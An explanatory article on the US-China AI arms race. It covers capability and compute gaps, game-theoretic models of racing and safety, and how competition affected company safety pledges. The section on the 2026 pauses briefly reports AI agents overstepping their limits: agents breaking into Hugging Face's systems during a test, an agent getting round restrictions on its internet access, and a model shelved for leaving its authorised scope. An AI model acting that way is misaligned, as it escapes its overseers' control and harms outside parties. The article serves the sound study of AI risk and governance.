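# AI Arms Races Between States and Treaties Brokered by AI

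## The contest between states to build advanced AI

An AI arms race is a contest in which states speed up the development of artificial intelligence mainly because they fear a rival will get ahead. In 2026 the main contestants are the United States and China, whose companies make almost all of the strongest systems. The fear centers on two kinds of AI that developers hope to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A state that had either one well before its rivals might gain great wealth and military power, and perhaps a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else, including nuclear powers.

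Companies train these systems by feeding enormous quantities of text and other data through a program called a model and adjusting the model until it performs well. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips, mostly in data centres. Compute interests governments because chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop at a border, unlike ideas.

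An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended, and misaligned if it pursues others. Developers cannot yet guarantee alignment, especially for systems more intelligent than they are, so the winner of this contest, unlike the winner of a race to build a faster bomber, may end up with a machine that works against it. A state that thinks a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry instead of taking its time over this problem. Some writers hope that AI systems could relieve this pressure by brokering an agreement between the rivals. Others expect one side to win outright.

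### The security dilemma

States can come to fear each other even when neither is aggressive. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds and both end up worse off. Suppose two neighbouring countries have ten tanks each. One of them, remembering an old invasion, buys ten more purely for defence. The other can count the tanks but can't be sure why they were bought, so it buys ten as well. Both countries are now poorer and neither is safer, and in a crisis waiting is more dangerous for each of them.

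AI fits the pattern fairly well, because the same system can often be used for both defence and attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), discusses Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that proved very good at finding flaws in software. Mythos found a 27-year-old weakness in an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to the model, which its supporters saw as a precaution. From Beijing's point of view, the United States had, for at least six months, a powerful means of breaking into computers that China lacked. Ferguson calls Chinese insecurity about this rational, and he suggests that China might respond by seizing control of the waters around Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. That response is conjecture,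 and his direct evidence of Chinese alarm is thin. It is chiefly an article in which the head of China's state security ministry called for more work on preventing risks from frontier technologies.

### Models, chips and money in late 2026

The best Chinese models released by the middle of 2026 were roughly six to eight months behind the best American ones. This lag is how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found in data ending in December 2025 that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), examined V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found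 it about eight months behind. In June the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to an OpenAI model of December 2025, a lag of six months, and similar in cyber skills to an Anthropic model of February 2026, a lag of four.

It is harder to say whether the gap is growing. CAISI's charts in the spring showed it widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that the agency probably has its own political agenda, and that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap.

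Much smaller estimates of the gap mostly come from comparing scores instead of dates. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index that 2.7 percent separated the two countries' top models. In October, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap on the LiveBench tests at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. A percentage gap means little once a test is easy for all the models. In CAISI's trials, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on competition mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On a harder, unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent.

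Chinese models tend to lag further behind on unpublished tests than on public ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites work by Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on unpublished ones. He thinks Chinese labs may be training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

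Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A July assessment by government testers, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed it significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber skills. By late November, the same index gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reported those scores, suggests that the lag could reach nine months. To support this estimate, the article cites an Epoch AI finding of a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence. But that finding seems to come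 from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only cyber skills and compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, rather than China with America. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four months since January 2026.

All of these figures concern models that outsiders can test. What either country's laboratories have in hand and have not released is another matter.

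The American lead over China is much larger in compute than in models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the compute advantage at roughly 16 to one. US-led export controls keep the best chips out of China, along with the Dutch lithography machines needed to make them in quantity. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running a model. Chinese companies have partly got round the shortage by renting American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In the autumn of 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on these rentals, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases as a result.

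The United States also leads in AI investment and revenue. Stanford's index puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global. Rough estimates put American AI investment at more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, and Chinese investment at about $200 billion over the past decade. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies do lead on price. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg Businessweek had several models build a website for the same imaginary coffee shop, Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99.

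### Whether it is an arms race

US officials talk about AI as a race. The White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race", and its legislative framework of March 2026 refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if America does not win in AI, "then it's game over". Such talk has affected policy. In May 2026 President Trump held back an order on government review of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want anything to get in the way. The version he signed on 2 June asks companies to submit their models voluntarily. Ferguson, who recounts this episode, also reports that a political fund backed by AI investors had raised more than $125 million in a year while arguing that regulation would give China superiority. The fear of China therefore seems partly sincere and partly convenient,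 and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of it is sincere.

But dominance in AI could mean selling the most chips or setting the standards that other countries use, rather than building AGI. The plainest official call for AGI came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but does not set policy, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build it. Since then, the government has treated the companies' best models as strategic assets. On 12 June 2026 the administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

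The evidence is even more mixed for Beijing. The Chinese government's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, and Gregory Allen, of the Center for a New American Security, reported in 2019 that China's leaders considered being at the forefront of AI critical to future military and economic power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's goal. Yet the "AI Plus" plan that the State Council issued in August 2025 sets targets for adoption, which should exceed 70 percent for AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027 and exceed 90 percent by 2030. Many observers conclude that China mainly wants AI working in its factories, hospitals and offices. A country can be ahead or behind in a contest over adoption, but it cannot win permanently.

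The conduct of Chinese companies weakly supports this reading. Most of them publish their best models for anyone to download, which would be odd for a state to allow if it believed those models were about to decide the balance of power. But giving models away is also a sensible strategy for a company that is behind, and Alibaba has kept its newest large model, Qwen 4, closed.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington count many Chinese strengths that do little to advance frontier AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity does not replace missing chips. Famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American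 institutions in 2025. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Anthropic has proposed a lead of 12 to 24 months, two or three times the current one. If the lead Washington wants keeps growing, the United States may never feel ready to slow down.

China's AI progress also depends on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this drafting, after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. Chinese laboratories copy methods that American ones have already proven, and train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. On 8 September three American security agencies accused them of distilling aggressively and maliciously. The article estimates that without such help China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead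 of six or seven. If so, a slowdown in America would also slow China, at least for a time, and the claim that America loses a month of its lead for every month of restraint looks doubtful. The estimate depends on how much of the drafting would stop. Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst credits Chinese progress more to growing expertise and skill in getting the most out of domestic chips than to drafting.

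By the definition given at the start, the United States is in an arms race, because fear of China has visibly shaped what its government does. It is less clear whether China is in one. A security dilemma can arise either way, since it requires only that each government think the other might get AGI first and use it. In 2026, several American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, came out in favour of some kind of slowdown. El Financiero reported in October that neither government seemed willing to follow them, although the two had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI.

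### Four jobs for an AI broker

Ferguson's remedy is arms control, modeled on the agreements that Washington and Moscow reached during the Cold War. Human diplomats negotiated those agreements, and satellites and human inspectors checked compliance. An AI broker is an AI that helps states reach or keep an agreement, and the term covers four distinct jobs. Suppose the United States and China were considering a limit on the compute used to train any single model.

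An AI adviser works for one government, and only that government has to trust it. It might estimate what that government would lose under the limit, predict which terms the other side would accept, and draft the text.

An AI system could mediate between two governments. Each could tell it in confidence what it most fears and what it would concede, and the system could then propose a limit that both prefer to continuing the race. Both governments must believe that the system does not favour the other side and will not leak what they tell it.

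A verifier checks compliance once the limit is in force, perhaps by examining records from the chips in each country's data centres and reporting only whether either country has exceeded it. The verifier would see secrets that neither government would show to the other's inspectors.

The guarantor has the hardest job, which is to make the promise binding. It might control something both sides value and withhold it from a state that cheats, or it might run some of a state's own systems and refuse orders that break the treaty. Either way, a government has to give some real power to an AI whose alignment it may be unable to check.

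An AI that could do the harder of these jobs well would be very capable, and the country that built it first might prefer to use it to win the contest. When does this kind of help lead to a lasting agreement, and when does one side win?

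## Why racing lowers safety: the formal models

The simplest model of an arms race is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two states can each either race to AGI or go slowly. Each would most like to race while the other goes slowly, because it then wins. Its second choice is for both to go slowly, its third is for both to race, and its last is to go slowly while the other races. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that both go slowly.

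People who say that a state has no choice but to race usually have something like the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They think that racing brings a state more danger and perhaps less benefit than its advocates claim, and that it makes the rival more likely to race too. If they are right, states should rank the outcomes differently and the dilemma disappears. The prisoner's dilemma cannot show which ranking is correct, because the modeller chooses the ranking at the start. More detailed models derive it from factors such as how far ahead the leader is and how much the rivals mind losing to each other.

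### Racing to the Precipice

Many of the later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

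Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to losing.

Now suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*, the chance that its AI works. If it holds back instead, the leader wins, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the second team's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore holds back as long as

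*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that beyond this point the second team's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. With an enmity of 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and there is no risk of disaster. The teams' skill levels are the same in all three cases. In the middle case, the second team could win by cutting its safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. It would get the same payoff, half of 0.4, by holding back.

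The size of the lead matters as much as enmity. If the lead shrinks to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster rises back to 80 percent. If the two best teams are exactly level, any enmity drives safety to zero, because each can win by being slightly less careful than the other. This gives some support to the view in Washington that the United States needs a longer lead before it can slow down, though halving the enmity would help exactly as much as doubling the lead.

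Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. At these values, a team with the highest possible capability could take every precaution and still beat a team of below-average capability that took none.

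| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a bigger field.

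More surprisingly, the teams in the model are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity is high, the danger is greater if every team knows every team's capability than if each knows only its own, because teams that discover they are close in capability cut their precautions. This would be a problem for arms control, since inspectors tell each side what the other is doing.

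But the finding depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a higher score only makes victory more likely. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut corners on safety, or find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to do so. The second effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That may well describe AI, if the route to AGI is mostly building larger versions of today's models, so knowing rivals' capabilities may still make an AI race less safe.

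### Races with many rounds

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best move. Safe players take precautions, which reduce their payoff, and advance at normal speed. Unsafe players advance faster but risk a setback that wipes out their payoff. A third type begins safely and then does whatever its opponent did in the previous round.

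When the finish is near, the final prize is much larger than everything earned along the way, and the outcome depends on the speed gained by ignoring safety and on the risk of a setback. Suppose that unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast. If the risk is above 78 percent, players learn to be safe. Between 33 and 78 percent, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe play takes over even though everyone would do better if everyone were safe. Below 33 percent, unsafe play also takes over, but the players are better off for it. The lower boundary is 33 percent because a population of unsafe players wins prizes 1.5 times as fast, which is worth the danger only if each player keeps its winnings more than two-thirds of the time.

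The dilemma zone grows as more teams join the race, because the chance that at least one of them is unsafe rises. Players who copy their opponents do not help much, although copying encourages cooperation in many other repeated games, because one careful round against an unsafe opponent is enough to lose the prize. But when the finish is far away, safe players tend to do well without regulation, and Han and colleagues think that governments should sometimes encourage more risk.

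In this model, a player that suffers a setback loses only its winnings, so the 33 percent boundary should not be read as an acceptable risk for AGI. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which racers share the damage. The results for short races stayed the same, but they counted only the racers' welfare. A company can tolerate the risk of losing a product, but loss of control over a superintelligence would harm billions of people who had no share in the prize.

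*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains calculations for a similar game in which players respond to each other's choices instead of copying successful players. If the risk of disaster is below 51.5 percent, the only stable outcome is for both players to be unsafe. Above 92.1 percent, it is for both to be safe. In between, both outcomes are stable because each player prefers to do what it expects the other to do. In that range the players face a coordination game, and the obstacle to a good outcome is lack of trust rather than a temptation to cheat.

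*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the technology unless it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But if the rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it cuts corners to gamble for the lead, and the risk falls if it catches up. A leader that pulls slightly further ahead could therefore make its rival more reckless. Nobody knows how to translate China's lag of six to eight months into the model's terms, so we can't use the model to determine which case applies.

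Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can sometimes increase the danger. Suppose a state has a powerful AI weapon with a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster, considers this too risky, and uses an older weapon with a 5 percent chance instead. Safety researchers then reduce the powerful weapon's risk to 15 percent, and the state switches to it, tripling the chance of a disaster. This happens only when states are avoiding the riskiest version of the technology. If they are already using it, making it safer reduces the danger.

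### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a bleaker result. Two states are close to deploying AGI, and the first to do so wins everything. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *p* the AGI is aligned and brings the winner a prize of *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The first state to deploy can expect

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*,

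and the other can expect −(1 − *p*)*D*, because the catastrophe would hit it as well. The term for the catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. A state would rather go first whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however terrible the catastrophe might be.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs 200 and the chance of alignment is 50 percent. The state that deploys first can expect to lose 60, and the other 100. So each hurries to deploy even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region, and with these numbers it runs from 20 to 220. If a catastrophe costs 400, it runs from 20 to 420. The lower limit stays the same, so a worse catastrophe does not slow the race and only widens the range of prizes for which racing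 is a mistake.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds its fire can expect to survive. In his model, waiting protects nobody.

The incentive to hurry is even greater if a state thinks it is more careful than its rival. With the same numbers, a state that thinks it has a 60 percent chance of aligning its AI, and its rival a 50 percent chance, gains an extra 20 from going first because this reduces the risk of catastrophe. This extra incentive grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the states most afraid of misaligned AI may be the most eager to build AI. Tan points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work in roughly this way.

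He suggests two remedies. A regulator could require anyone who deploys AGI to post a deposit, which they would forfeit if the system lacked an independent safety certificate. To close the suicide region entirely, the penalty would have to be twice what one state would lose in the catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could pay. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need about 48 percent of it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) found that a related bargain, in which the state that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries, can sometimes be self-enforcing. Otherwise, a promise to share AGI has a commitment problem, since the winner might be powerful enough to break it.

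The weak point of Tan's argument is that he compares deploying with waiting while the rival deploys. The second state expects to lose 100 only because its rival will deploy anyway, with the same risk. If both states waited, neither would lose anything. Tan acknowledges that he is modelling a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of the RAND Corporation, in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of moving first.

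### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. In its model, each of two states either pauses or races. The winner's superintelligence has a 15 percent chance of escaping control if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0 when the winner takes everything, and a loss of control harms both states by *C*.

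If two states are equally capable and luck plays a modest part, each has an even chance of a safe win when both pause, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but it runs the 15 percent risk, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 once *C* is greater than about 1.6. Below that, the states face a prisoner's dilemma and both race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they face a coordination game, in which each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each does best to pause even if the other races.

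This changes when one state is ahead. If its lead is 0.2 and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the state behind races because cutting corners is its only real chance. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. The state behind resembles the reckless second state in the work of Stafford and colleagues. A government that is ahead would have to want a pause very much to accept pausing while its rival races.

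Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite result from Tan because they assume that a state's own restraint makes catastrophe less likely. In Tan's model, a state that waits faces the same danger as one that deploys, so the harm from a catastrophe cancels out when the two choices are compared. In theirs, a joint pause removes the danger, so the harm affects the choice and outweighs the prize if it is large enough.

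Roussel and colleagues' model differs more subtly from *Racing to the Precipice*, by adding luck and making the choice about safety all or nothing. They stress that they also allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of victory, but a greater fear of catastrophe is equivalent to lower enmity in the older model. A *C* of 1.6 corresponds to an enmity of just under 0.4. In the older model, two equal teams with that enmity would still abandon all precautions if they knew each other's capabilities, because either could win by being slightly less careful. Luck and the all-or-nothing choice prevent this. If Roussel and colleagues' states could reduce safety by any amount, *C* would have to reach 4, rather than 1.6, before a joint pause was stable.

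The model also makes a pause look more attractive by assuming that one of the pausing states still ends up with superintelligence, and that it is certain to be safe. The "moratorium" is therefore a slower race, and it would be less attractive if it left some risk. The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control consists mostly of open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes, much of it from 2023 and 2024. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe.

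*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides some independent support for the general pattern. It models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible only when capabilities get ahead of safety. When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is high, they keep pace with safety research, at least if each responds only to the current state of the race. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen. The threat that a rival will start racing again can help discourage each company from racing.

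Fudenberg and Koh think that their results might also apply to the United States and China. They found that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This finding is the opposite of what *Racing to the Precipice* would suggest. It seems more relevant to a treaty, because teams in the older model cannot respond to what they learn by holding back together.

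### What the models leave out

In most of these models, the difficulty of making AI safe is fixed, and racing affects only how much care each side takes. But racing could also slow the research needed to make AI safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it would divert time and resources from safety research, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research, and encourage secrecy that would hinder public debate about the risks. If so, the models underestimate how dangerous racing is.

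Most of these models also assume that the players agree about the risk, but some experts think misaligned AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe and others think the idea is absurd. If several states or companies can build superintelligence, the least worried one will probably build it first, and it may be the least worried because it has underestimated the risk.

The players are also single minds, unlike governments. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American administration has to think about the next election, which may reward decisions that harm the country in the long run. They also point out that the race in their model stops when somebody wins. A real state that lost might carry on and build its own superintelligence, with its own chance of disaster.

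Finally, in *Racing to the Precipice*, every precaution slows a team down. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that an AI may need some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world. A company can't sell an AI agent that ignores its instructions, and a general can't use one. If each unit of safety in the model reduced a team's speed by only half a unit, the leader's safety would double. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 80 percent to 60 percent. If safety didn't slow teams down, they would have no reason to skimp on it.

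But safety work that makes AI more useful can also speed up the race. Training models on human feedback was partly a safety technique, and it helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Those products brought in more money for building stronger models. The precautions that matter most for superintelligence may be ones with no commercial benefit, such as delaying a release for months to look for signs of misalignment. A state in a hurry would have good reason to keep the safety work that makes AI more useful and drop the rest.

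## Evidence that competition has pushed safety aside

In most formal models, developers take fewer precautions when a rival is close. Governments and companies rarely admit to this, but in February 2026 Anthropic cited its competitors when it withdrew a promise to pause.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2023 text made this promise regardless of what other companies did, with an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly.

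The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed this promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

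Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will hold back a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay if it has to. The models predict restraint under roughly the same conditions, when one side has a long lead or trusts its rivals to hold back too. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case in many of the models. Anthropic kept an appendix of commitments about competitors in its July version.

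Competition was one of several reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) also explained in its announcement that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that found nobody could yet secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Because of this difficulty, Anthropic might have had to pause one day, and competition made it unwilling to do so.

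The announcement contains some evidence that rivalry can help safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse on its own, and it considered the burden reasonable. This is a company's account of its own record, but it suggests that companies can take manageable precautions while competing, and that competition makes promises to stop development harder to keep.

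### China as a reason not to regulate

While Anthropic was worried about other AI developers, American politicians more often name China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Abiri (2025), collects examples. President Trump has described AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and in the same speech warned about authoritarian regimes using AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters argued that without the ban, America would lose the race to China.

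Appeals to competition with China do not always succeed in blocking AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation. These appeals are also sometimes aimed at rules that are not about safety. *Against racing to AGI* points out that OpenAI has used competition with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material.

The US government has also acted in ways that are hard to explain if it is racing single-mindedly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government would hardly allow these sales if it were convinced that the first country to reach AGI would control the future. The best evidence that fear of China has affected American safety policy is still Trump's decision in May 2026 to hold back the order on reviewing new models.

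### The pauses of 2026

Several companies did slow down in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. For two weeks afterwards, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

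OpenAI went further after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, pausing all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Shortly afterwards, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

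OpenAI and Anthropic are close competitors, and even a few weeks might matter, so a company in a perfectly decisive race would not have paused. But the pauses followed visible failures, and most were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. An agent that attacks other companies is also a legal and commercial problem for its seller, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to fix the fault. A long pause over a danger that had not caused a visible failure would be much better evidence that companies can put safety ahead of competition.

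Companies made these decisions, so it is hard to draw conclusions about states from them. A company that pauses may lose customers, while a government may fear losing its independence. But a government can also make a pause safer in ways no company can, such as by restraining all its own laboratories at once and negotiating with a foreign rival.

The US government has delayed access to leading models. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. The government can evidently stop the country's strongest companies from selling their best products in the middle of a race. But a state racing hard would also want to keep dangerous capabilities away from foreigners. The restrictions limited who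 could use the models and did not require anyone to stop building better ones.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. The statement had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

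The letter claims that the world could not deliberately slow all frontier AI development even if it wanted to. It doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among developers that progress may soon have to slow, and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

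This is useful testimony, since the signatories work inside the race and many of them would lose money if it slowed. It is weaker evidence that they have no choice. Somebody in a coordination game would say "We would stop if the others did", but so would somebody who wanted to carry on and be thought responsible. The companies gave up little by signing, because the letter asked for tools rather than a binding limit, and gave up more in their later, brief pauses.

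### Games with human players

No state has built AGI yet, so researchers have had people role-play the decisions governments might face. In the best-known exercise, Intelligence Rising, teams play the governments of the United States and China and the companies developing AI, and facilitators decide the consequences of the teams' choices.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game that reporters watched in Paris. The 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

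Over four years and 43 games of Intelligence Rising, facilitators found that races between the teams were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often negotiated agreements but had trouble making them robust. These patterns fit the formal models well, but partly because the game's designers know the theory of arms races and wrote the rules that determine how dangerous a race is.

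When experienced officials in a game cut off a rival's chips within an hour, their choice is some evidence of how such people behave under pressure. The moderator decides the consequences, such as a higher risk of invasion, so these are evidence only of what the moderator believes. Even the players' choices may mislead, because nobody dies in a game and reckless players don't have to face voters or generals. A game also compresses years into an afternoon, which leaves little time for the trust or bureaucratic delay that might restrain a real government.

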